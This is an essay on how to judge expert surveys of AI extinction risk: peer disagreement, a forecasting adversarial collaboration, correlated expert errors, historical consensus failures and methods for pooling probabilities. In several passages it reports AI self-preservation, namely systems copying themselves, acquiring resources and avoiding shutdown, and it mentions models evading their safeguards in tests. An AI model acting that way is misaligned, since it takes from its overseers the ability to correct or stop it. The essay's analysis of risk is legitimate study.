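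Yudkowsky is also one of the best-known people who warn of extinction, so readers have to decide how far to defer to him. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* examines his earlier views and argues that it was unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to be very confident of a fast take-off, in which AI quickly goes from modest to vastly superhuman abilities. The case for a fast take-off had large gaps at the time, and a number of people found slower progress more plausible once other writers had set out the arguments for it. This is a reason for caution about Yudkowsky's present confidence, but it doesn't refute his current arguments.

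### When equals disagree

Philosophers use the term "epistemic peers" for people who are equally well placed to answer a question. *Epistemic modesty* (2017) describes the purest case as meeting someone who is exactly as intelligent, rational and well informed as oneself and who shares one's basic assumptions. Philosophers with a conciliatory view think peers who disagree should move towards each other's opinions, while those with a steadfast view think a person may sometimes keep her own.

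Adam Elga defends a conciliatory view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Suppose two friends with equally good eyesight watch a close horse race and disagree about which horse won. Before the race, each would have said that if they disagreed, they were equally likely to be right. Elga argues that they should still think so after the race, unless something unusual happened, such as one of them being distracted.

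Elga supports this by asking what would happen if one of the friends trusted herself slightly more in every disagreement. After a hundred races, she would believe that she had been right in most of their disputes, and so had the better eyesight, without having checked a single result. Nobody can discover that they are more reliable than a friend merely by disagreeing with him, so Elga concludes that the extra trust was wrong from the start.

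Thomas Kelly replies in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that Elga's view leaves out the original evidence. Suppose two peers study the same data, which make a claim 20% likely. One reasons correctly and says 20%, while the other makes a mistake and says 80%. On Elga's view, both should move to 50%, which gives the mistake as much weight as the correct reasoning. Kelly thinks a peer's opinion is evidence that one may have gone wrong, but that the data still count, so the person who read them correctly should stay closer to 20%. He adds a case in which both peers misread the same data and say 70% and 90%. Splitting the difference gives 80%, and it would be strange if that became reasonable just because two people had made similar mistakes.

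Kelly's description of what the evidence supports is plausible but hard to use. The person who made the mistake also believes she read the data correctly, and Kelly's view gives her no way to find out that she didn't. Lewis suggests that critics of the conciliatory view are often defending a person's right to keep her opinion rather than claiming that she will be more accurate if she does.

For AI risk, both views apply less to a layperson than to the experts themselves. Elga accepts that people in complicated disputes often don't regard each other as peers, because they also disagree about many connected questions. This is true of Hinton and LeCun, who disagree about how current systems work and what it will take to build better ones. A layperson, who is not a peer of either, is like the outsider asked about the oak tree. He has no opinion of his own to defend, and it is reasonable for him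 to treat both sides equally if he can't tell which is more reliable.

Experts may also do more good if they don't adjust their public views toward those of their peers. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that people who serve as experts should judge the evidence for themselves, even if the rest of us should often defer. If every researcher adopted the median of the last survey, the next survey would reveal nothing new. Lewis suggests that people keep two probabilities, one based on their own assessment and one that takes other people's views into account. He recommends reporting the first, so that others don't count the same opinion twice, and acting on the second. ESPAI does not ask respondents which of the two they are giving.

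### Two months of argument between worried and unworried forecasters

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested what happens when people who disagree about AI risk study each other's arguments for a long time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the results. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the journal Risk Analysis. The researchers called the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

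Eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI took part in the project, which Open Philanthropy funded. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all given AI-caused extinction less than a 1% chance in XPT and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and other people in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

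The sceptics first read the main arguments for concern. Participants from the two groups then debated on an online forum and held video calls in pairs, where they had to summarise each other's views. They and the researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change the participants' estimates of the risk. Most of these questions were due to be settled by 2030.

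All participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Unlike ESPAI's question, this definition excludes a future in which billions of people live comfortably but have lost control to machines.

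| Group | Starting median | Final median | Starting mean | Final mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median hardly moved, and their mean fell slightly. If the two groups had met halfway, both would have ended near 12.5%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI, so the small convergence was partly a reaction to the news. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began, and politicians were starting to discuss regulation.

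The groups did agree about some things. The median participant in each group gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would lead to a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, a category that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. They disagreed mainly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* notes that many sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high.

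Much of the remaining disagreement came from general assumptions about the world. The sceptics expected large changes to happen slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants trusted such arguments more, and pointed out that many large animals died out after humans arrived. No single crux came close to resolving the disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

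These results count against the hope that good arguments will make authority unnecessary. The participants could summarise the other side's case well, so they had seen the same arguments, but the two sides' final medians still differed by a factor of more than 160. How convincing people found an argument depended on what they already believed about how the world changes. A reader who finds one side's case overwhelming after a weekend has reason for caution, because capable people studied it for much longer and were not persuaded.

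These results don't support deference either, because a layperson who wants to defer still has to choose between 0.12% and 20%. They also don't refute the conciliatory view, which is about what people should do, not what they actually do. But if even practised forecasters with two months to talk don't move towards each other, a reader can't assume that the experts in a survey have already taken their critics' opinions into account. Participants who held firm have little reason to feel reassured, since members of both groups felt justified in keeping their estimates and the two medians can't both be good.

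The study had only 22 participants, and the researchers picked them for their disagreement, so it can't show how far apart experts are in general. Two months may also be too short for people to change their basic assumptions. Still, the participants were willing to defer, but mainly to people whose reasoning they already trusted. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is probably more because participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence than because they want to conform.

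## Why can an expert consensus be wrong?

Experts can agree on something false if they share a mistake. Agreement among a thousand researchers strongly supports an answer if they reached it from different evidence, but if they all took it from one textbook, their agreement provides little more evidence than the textbook alone. This matters for AI surveys because AI researchers share much of their training and evidence, and often their employers.

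### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority can be far more reliable than any of its members. His theorem covers questions with two possible answers, such as whether a defendant is guilty. It assumes that all jurors have the same probability, above 50%, of being right, and that their errors are independent, so that one juror's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the jury and approaches 100%.

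Suppose three jurors are each independently right 60% of the time. All three are right in 21.6% of cases (0.6³), and exactly two are right in 43.2% (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the majority is right in 64.8%. With 17 jurors the figure passes 80%, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*. If each juror is right only 51% of the time, it takes 1,771 of them to reach 80%. But if each is right less than half the time, adding jurors makes the majority less accurate. Three jurors who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority in only 35.2% of cases.

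Real jurors' errors are rarely independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that a secret ballot stops jurors from influencing one another's votes, but they have still heard the same witnesses. If a convincing witness lies, most of the jury will make the same mistake.

Suppose the evidence is sound in 80% of trials and misleading in the other 20%. Each juror has a 70% chance of being right when the evidence is sound and a 30% chance when it is misleading, which makes 62% overall. If the jurors' errors were independent, a large enough jury would almost never be wrong. But a large jury will get nearly every trial with misleading evidence wrong, so its reliability levels off at 80%.

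### How many independent answers does a survey contain?

AI surveys ask for numbers instead of verdicts, but shared errors limit them in the same way. As Clemen and Winkler showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller set of independent ones. In the simplest case, N experts are equally accurate and every pair of them has the same correlation ρ between their errors, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The formula is then:

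effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If each expert's error has variance σ² (the average squared error), the average of n independent estimates has error variance σ²/n, and the average of N correlated estimates has error variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. Setting these two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula.

| Number of experts | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
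| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,489 | 94 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

The last row uses the 1,489 people whose answers AI Impacts combined in ESPAI 2024. With a correlation of only 0.1, they provide about as much information as 10 independent respondents. A million respondents would also be equivalent to about 10, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) calls this result surprising and notes that one more correlated expert usually adds very little. The business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge gives an example in which ten similar experts provide the same information as two or three independent sources, which corresponds to a correlation between about 0.26 and 0.44.

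If each respondent's estimate were typically off by 20 percentage points, the average of 1,489 independent estimates would typically be off by about half a point. If the respondents' errors had a correlation of 0.1, the average would typically be off by about six points. The 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody can compare estimates of extinction risk with the outcome to find the real correlation. Correlated errors make the average a less accurate estimate of the risk, but the large sample is still useful for measuring what researchers believe.

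The philosopher Boaz Miller points out in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that critical discussion and a division of labour can improve a group's conclusions even though they make its members depend on each other. For example, if ten experts are typically off by 20 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, their average is typically off by about nine points. If discussion halves each expert's error but raises the correlation to 0.5, the average is typically off by about seven points.

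Agreement among experts is a poor measure of their accuracy. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined panels of experts who had estimated quantities that later became known. How closely the experts agreed did not predict how well their panel performed. Larger panels stated their uncertainty more accurately, but their percentage errors were larger.

### How experts come to share mistakes

People can copy one another's conclusions without learning the reasons for them. Suppose scientists judge a hypothesis in turn. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and each hears the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. If the first two call the hypothesis true, the third should agree even if her own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth scientist learns nothing from the third's verdict and faces the same choice, so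 he agrees too. Economists call this an information cascade.

Cascades can start from bad luck. The first two scientists both have correct evidence in 49% of cases and both have misleading evidence in 9%. In the remaining cases, their verdicts cancel out and the process starts again with the next two. About 16% of cascades (9/58) are therefore wrong, and adding more verdicts won't correct them.

Many respondents to AI surveys have probably seen earlier results, although they don't answer one after another. The 241 language models that Kauk questioned are a more extreme case of shared information. They came from 33 developers, but the middle 90% of their estimates ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 100%. The models had learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent judges would be.

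Experts who never copy each other can still make the same mistake because they have the same training and look at the same evidence. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled agreement between judges and found that it depends heavily on how closely related the pieces of information they use are. Doctors who all read the same blood test tend to make the same diagnosis. AI researchers read the same papers and run the same benchmarks, so they may misjudge progress in the same direction.

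Experts' training also shapes what they doubt. In interviews by Field and colleagues, academics described scepticism as part of their culture after decades of broken promises about AI. Peer review rewards criticism too. Researchers at AI companies had instead watched systems overcome obstacles that people had called fundamental. Interviewees reported that colleagues at similar institutions tended to think as they did, so a hundred answers from one laboratory may contain much less information than a hundred from different places.

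Careers and money can push estimates in either direction. One interviewee said that academics who discuss an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another said they feared losing funding. At the AI companies, managers encouraged such discussions. Sceptical interviewees pointed out that these companies depend on investors and gain by exaggerating what their systems can do. An employee with shares may also want to believe that the product is safe. These pressures might partly cancel out, but only in a survey that covers many institutions.

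Experts sometimes agree in public on something they dispute in private. According to Miller, the leading geneticists who wrote a 1956 consensus report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences disagreed strongly about safe doses. They hid this partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and partly because they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty. An anonymous survey is less vulnerable to this problem than a joint statement.

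Self-selection into a field can produce agreement before anyone has done any research. Most theologians believe in God, largely because believers are more likely to study theology. Interviewees at AI companies told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" in advanced AI often leave universities to join these companies. The staff may therefore have high expectations of AI because of what they have seen at work, or because people who already had such expectations were more likely to apply.

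Selection can also skew a survey toward optimists. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone may refuse to help build it, and so never write the papers that would get them invited to take part in ESPAI. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may over-represent researchers optimistic about the field's potential. Unlike non-response bias, this problem would remain even if every invited researcher replied.

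### Expertise in the wrong subject

Someone can know a great deal about building AI systems and little about how those systems might escape control. Severin Field investigated this in his 2025 paper *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship that Field attended.

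Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. The table gives the share who had never heard of each idea or had only heard its name.

| Concept | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | How to supervise AI that is more capable than humans | 58% |
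| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Methods by which computers learn from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A basic method for estimating the probability of an outcome | 2% |
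| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | Networks that represent how uncertain quantities depend on each other | 41% |

According to the detailed results, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Others had heard of it or knew a little about it, so the abstract is wrong to state that only 21% had heard of it. This gap in knowledge still matters because the idea is central to the argument that an AI would resist being switched off whatever its goal.

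People who knew the safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% believed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. His data only weakly support this. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of only 0.23 with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Part of the correlation probably came from the roughly ten safety researchers, who knew the concepts professionally and were by far the most worried. People may also read about safety because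 they are already worried.

Field's experiment is evidence against the explanation that experts simply lack information. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions barely changed, and he found no significant difference between the passages' effects. But respondents spent less than five minutes reading, and only 87 of the 111 continued to the final part of the survey.

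A sceptic could also say that experts don't need to know a field's jargon if the field is mistaken, just as astronomers don't need to know the vocabulary of astrology. People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Although most respondents didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. The survey is therefore good evidence that many machine-learning experts haven't studied the arguments about control, but not that studying them would change their minds.

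### Continental drift, stomach ulcers and atomic power

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and the same fossils and rock formations occur on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea for half a century. They explained the fossils by sunken land bridges. They also had a serious objection to drift, because physicists had calculated that the forces Wegener suggested were much too weak to move a continent. Wegener had also claimed that Greenland was moving away from Europe by metres a year, when the true speed is a few centimetres.

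New evidence from the ocean floor changed geologists' minds in the 1960s. Surveys found matching magnetic stripes in the rock on either side of ridges, which showed that new crust forms at the ridges and spreads outwards. The continents move with large plates of the Earth's outer shell instead of ploughing through the sea floor. The experts had been right to reject Wegener's mechanism but wrong to conclude that no other mechanism existed.

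For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, the medical consensus was that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, although some researchers suspected bacteria. Miller identifies several independent reasons why the mistake lasted. In 1954 Palmer, a prominent scientist, published a paper that seemed to refute the bacterial theory, whose supporters had much lower status. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies also had little reason to support the theory, since a single course of antibiotics would replace the antacids that patients took for years.

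In 1984 the Australian doctor Barry Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria, developed an inflamed stomach and treated himself with antibiotics. His experiment attracted attention, but one case could not show what causes most ulcers. Clinical trials did more to persuade doctors, because they showed that ulcers rarely came back after antibiotics removed the bacteria. Marshall and his colleague Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

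Philosophers disagree about why the consensus that acid caused ulcers lasted. Paul Thagard thinks the theory that bacteria caused them didn't explain the evidence well enough before the mid-1980s, while Kevin Zollman blames extreme opinions combined with the rapid spread of information. Miller objects that both leave out money and status. He also uses the case against Aviezer Tucker, who argued that a large and varied group is unlikely to agree unless its members know the answer. Miller's reply is that companies, physiologists and doctors had different reasons for favouring the acid theory, so they agreed without knowing the answer.

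The physicist Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in a speech in September 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good evidence. Scientists in his laboratory had split lithium nuclei with protons, and each split released energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the experiment used far more energy than it produced.

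The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of a way around the problem. If a neutron could split a nucleus and release two more neutrons, these could split further nuclei, and the reaction would sustain itself. Szilard didn't know which element would do this. In late 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium, and experiments in 1939 showed that each split releases more neutrons. Most physicists changed their minds within months, and the first reactor ran in December 1942. Rutherford had been right about every method he knew, but he had assumed there were no others.

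People on both sides of the AI debate can make Rutherford's mistake of assuming that nobody will find another way to do what current methods can't. One person might say that AI can't become dangerous because current models lack some ability, and another might say that humans can't control a superintelligence because current safeguards fail.

### AI researchers' doubts about neural networks

AI researchers misjudged the method modern AI depends on. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built an early neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections cannot learn some simple tasks, such as recognising when exactly one of two inputs is on. Many researchers took this as a reason to give up on neural networks in general, although networks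 with more layers don't have this limit.

Researchers learned to train such networks in the 1980s, but most of the field preferred other methods in the 1990s and 2000s. Those methods had a clearer mathematical basis and often worked as well or better on the small datasets of the time. In 2012 a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a contest to identify objects in photographs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for about 15% of the images, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Within a few years most researchers in the area had switched to neural networks.

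Much of the evidence against neural networks was sound when researchers collected it, but few people predicted how much difference more data and computing power would make. Researchers who joined the field after 2012 learned that networks keep improving as they get larger, and they could now share the opposite mistake of expecting too much from them. However, only 27% of respondents in Field's survey agreed that existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

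### Why famous dissenters are misleading

People remember Wegener, Marshall and Szilard because they were right, so their cases don't show that lone dissenters are usually right. Suppose that 1,000 scientists reject a consensus and 20 of them are correct. If historians write about all 20 but only about 10 of the 980 who were wrong, about two-thirds of the famous dissenters will have been right, even though only 2% of all the dissenters were.

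The biologist Peter Duesberg is remembered for wrongly denying that HIV causes AIDS, against the view of nearly all other scientists. South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki took such doubts seriously and invited Duesberg onto an advisory panel in 2000. Mbeki's government delayed the use of effective drugs, and later estimates attribute more than 300,000 deaths to the delay.

The choice of historical cases can also favour one side of a debate. People who fear AI often cite Rutherford, and sceptics can cite Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Both examples show that an expert can be confidently wrong. To find out how often a consensus fails, historians would need a sample of scientific claims chosen without knowing how they turned out.

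It is also unclear who counts as a dissenter on AI. Yann LeCun's estimate is far below the median of AI researchers, and Roman Yampolskiy's is far above it. Treating a minority view as a sign of insight would therefore support two conflicting estimates.

### When agreement indicates knowledge

Miller argues that agreement is a reason to believe a claim only if knowledge best explains the agreement. He gives three conditions, each a matter of degree, that make other explanations, such as luck or a shared bias, less likely. First, the experts must mean the same thing and use the same standards of evidence, which he calls social calibration. Second, several kinds of evidence must appear to support the claim, and the experts must not ignore or suppress evidence against it. Third, the group must be socially diverse.

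Miller illustrates why diversity matters with a hypothetical case in which scientists agree that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and studies of patients and of smoke chemistry all support them. If tobacco companies turn out to have paid for every study, the agreement becomes suspect, even though the evidence looked consistent. A similar agreement among smokers and non-smokers, in public and private laboratories, would be much more convincing.

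The consensus that humans are warming the climate meets all three conditions well. Climate scientists measure the same quantities in the same units. Laboratory physics shows that carbon dioxide traps heat, and thermometers, satellites and ocean instruments all record warming. The upper atmosphere has cooled while the lower atmosphere has warmed, which would not happen if a brighter sun were the cause. The researchers work in many disciplines and countries. Even scientists at the oil company Exxon, which had a financial interest in the opposite conclusion, predicted the warming with good accuracy in the late 1970s and 1980s.

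AI surveys do much worse on the first condition. Miller describes agreement in a poll as a typical case of accidental consensus, because each person has their own reasons and may understand the question differently. One ESPAI respondent who answers 10% may be thinking of extinction within decades, while another who gives the same answer may be thinking of a permanent dictatorship in a thousand years. XPT did better because it defined extinction precisely and set a deadline.

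The evidence about AI risk is also mixed. Tests in which models evade their safeguards support concern, while years of widespread use without a catastrophe give some support to the sceptics. However, we can't tell from today's models how models with much greater abilities would behave. After two months of debate, the Forecasting Research Institute's worried and unworried forecasters still gave estimates of the risk that differed by a factor of more than 160. By comparison, climate scientists' estimates of how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause differ by a factor of about two.

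ESPAI does better on diversity, since it invites thousands of authors from many countries. But few of them are women, and nearly all are AI researchers, whose careers depend on the technology. Some of Field and colleagues' interviewees reported more scepticism about an intelligence explosion in China, Germany and Britain than in Silicon Valley, although Field and colleagues call this evidence limited. Adding superforecasters, economists or historians would make the group more diverse, but the XPT results suggest it would also weaken any agreement.

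If expert agreement on a claim fails Miller's conditions, the claim can still be true, but the agreement adds no support beyond the reasons individual experts give.

### Is there a consensus about AI risk?

Researchers' estimates of the risk span nearly the whole scale, so there is no consensus about its size. A median can be calculated however much people disagree. If half of a group answered 0% and the other half 20%, the median would be 10%, even though nobody gave that answer.

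Complete agreement is too strict a test of consensus. Miller notes that if each of 100 people independently has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all of them accept it is only about 0.6%, but the chance that at least 90 do is almost 99%. Scientists agree that HIV causes AIDS, for example, despite a few dissenters. Even by this looser standard, opinions about the probability of extinction are much too far apart to count as a consensus.

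Experts also disagree about more immediate questions. Saeri and colleagues describe their panel's top concerns as showing "dispersion rather than consensus", since only 27% of the experts picked the most common one. In a LEAP survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, respondents estimated the chance that AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

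Field's respondents seem closer to two camps than to a consensus. Those who expected future AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think that people can always turn them off and that the risks are overstated. Those who expected AIs to develop their own drives tended to want more caution.

Taking the risk seriously has much wider support. In Field's survey, only 17% agreed that safety work often wastes time and slows important progress, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% also thought people generally overstate these risks, so at least a fifth of respondents must have held both views.

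Experts who disagree widely can still share a mistake. In XPT, experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the risk of extinction, yet both groups underestimated AI progress. INSEAD Knowledge warns that when forecasters depend on one another, the spread of their predictions can make the uncertainty look much smaller than it is. The range of answers in a survey therefore doesn't show how far the group as a whole might be from the truth.

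## How should survey figures be turned into a probability of one's own?

A reader can turn survey figures into her own probability in six steps. She fixes the outcome and the deadline, chooses surveys that asked about that outcome, pools the answers, widens the result to allow for shared errors and framing effects, updates it on later evidence, and states a range. The arithmetic is simple, but several steps depend on judgment, so two careful people can reach different ranges. In this example, the reader wants to know how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, by 2100.

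### Write down a guess first

One objection to starting from a survey figure is that people stay too close to the first number they see, an error psychologists call anchoring. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65.

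A survey median is better evidence than a number from a spun wheel, so it should have some influence on one's estimate. But it may have too much, especially when nobody has a good method for producing a different number. Anchoring may be one reason Geoffrey Hinton accepted the 10% figure already in the headlines.

The remedy is for the reader to write down her own estimate, with her main reasons, before she looks at any survey. If she writes 1% and then finds that researchers say 5%, she can ask whether they know something she doesn't or assume something she rejects. Without a written record, she could easily come to believe that she had thought 5% all along. A reader who has already seen the surveys can still make independent estimates of things they rarely cover, such as whether people could correct a superhuman AI whose goals conflicted with theirs.

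### Fix the outcome and the deadline

Klainerman lists three personal estimates that show why the outcome and deadline should be specified first: more than 10% within ten years, about 50% with no time limit, and 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Their average, about 43%, is not a meaningful probability because the estimates cover different periods and the last is conditional.

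Converting an estimate from one deadline to another requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance of extinction within ten years would become about 54% by 2100 (1 − 0.9^7.4). But if the danger is concentrated in the few years when companies first build superhuman systems, the figure for 2100 might be barely above 10%. People who give estimates seldom say which pattern they assume, so it is safer to look for surveys that already use the deadline of interest.

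The best match for the example is the ESPAI question with a 100-year limit, which had a median of 5% in 2023. The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave 25% for the same outcome by 2100. The XPT superforecasters' 0.38% covers only extinction, so it is useful mainly as a low estimate. LEAP's forecasts are for a different outcome, the death of a tenth of humanity. The audience at the Harvard lecture was self-selected, since its members chose to come and hear about extinction.

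A chatbot's answer shouldn't count as another survey. The language models that Kauk questioned had probably been trained on the researchers' published answers, so averaging the two sets of answers would count the researchers' opinions twice.

### Pool the answers

Suppose five researchers answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 13.2%. The real answers to ESPAI's 100-year question were similar, with a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

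A third way to pool the answers is to average their log odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The natural logarithms of the five odds are −6.91, −4.60, −2.94, −2.20 and 0. Their average is −3.33, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 28, or a probability of 3.5%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that averaging log odds is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds.

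The three rules react very differently when one respondent changes their answer.

| Rule | Original answers | If 50% becomes 90% | If 0.1% becomes 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 13.2% | 21.2% | 13.2% |
| Average of log odds | 3.5% | 5.3% | 0.9% |

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) says the mean is right if one of several experts or models is correct and the reader can't tell which. If each of the five researchers were equally likely to be the one who understands AI, the reader's estimate should be 13.2%. But the mean misleads when a few people are confused. A comment on the essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. If nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10, the mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a ticket seem well worth buying.

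Another comment replies by applying the same numbers to a different situation. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine guess 1 in 100 million from the length of the sequence. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the coronavirus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. In this case, only the outlier's estimate is worth using. No rule that uses only the ten numbers can be right in both cases, so a reader also needs to know where the numbers came from.

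Averaging log odds gives weight to the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, a difference that hardly affects the mean of the probabilities. That makes sense if people give tiny probabilities only when they have strong evidence. In surveys about extinction, they may instead be expressing a feeling that the idea is absurd. A single answer of 0% is a bigger problem, because its log odds are minus infinity, which makes the pooled estimate zero whatever the other respondents answer. ESPAI's answers include zeros, so an analyst would have to replace them with a small number, and the choice of that number would affect the result.

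Averaging log odds can also give an event a different probability depending on which other events the analyst includes. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, one forecaster gives three possible outcomes 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. The first outcome gets 75% if the analyst pools all three and rescales them to add up to 100%, but 68% if the analyst pools only the answers about that outcome. A simple average of the two forecasts gives it 67.5% either way.

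The median is the least sensitive to careless or extreme answers, but it is unaffected by a minority that has good reason to be alarmed. It suits a survey of a thousand researchers who mostly answered quickly. For two specialists who have spent years on rival theories, the mean is usually better. Another commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* reports that the median and the average of log odds consistently beat the mean on settled questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Those questions weren't about unprecedented catastrophes, so this is only a modest reason to prefer the median here. The reader in the example starts from 5%.

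### Should the pooled figure be more extreme?

Pooled forecasts are often too close to 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes this partly to lopsided errors near the ends of the scale. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% may write 20% by mistake, but can't err as far in the other direction because the scale stops at 0%. Such errors raise the mean but not the median, which may account for part of the large gap between ESPAI's means and medians.

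The other explanation, that people give cautious answers when they know they are missing information, applies to the median as well. If ten forecasters each say 60% because of different evidence, someone who had all the evidence could be much more confident. If they all started from 50% and their evidence was independent, the right answer would be about 98%, because multiplying odds of 3 to 2 together ten times gives about 58 to 1.

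Researchers correct for this by extremising, which means pushing the pooled probability towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. They multiply its log odds by a number greater than 1. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which this improved scores in forecasting tournaments. But Baron and colleagues also found cases where the best multiplier was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already much too extreme. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows mathematically that a small push is more likely to improve a forecast than to harm it, though improvement isn't guaranteed.

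For AI risk, it isn't even clear whether to adjust a forecast up or down. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) explains that the adjustment should move a forecast away from a prior probability, meaning what people would believe without their particular evidence, which need not be 50%. Baron and colleagues use a multiplier of 2.5 as an illustration. With that multiplier, a median of 5% falls to 0.06% if the prior is 50%, but rises to 38% if the prior is 1%. Nobody knows the right prior for extinction, and researchers can find the right multiplier only by comparing forecasts with outcomes, so the reader should leave the 5% as it is.

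### Widen the range

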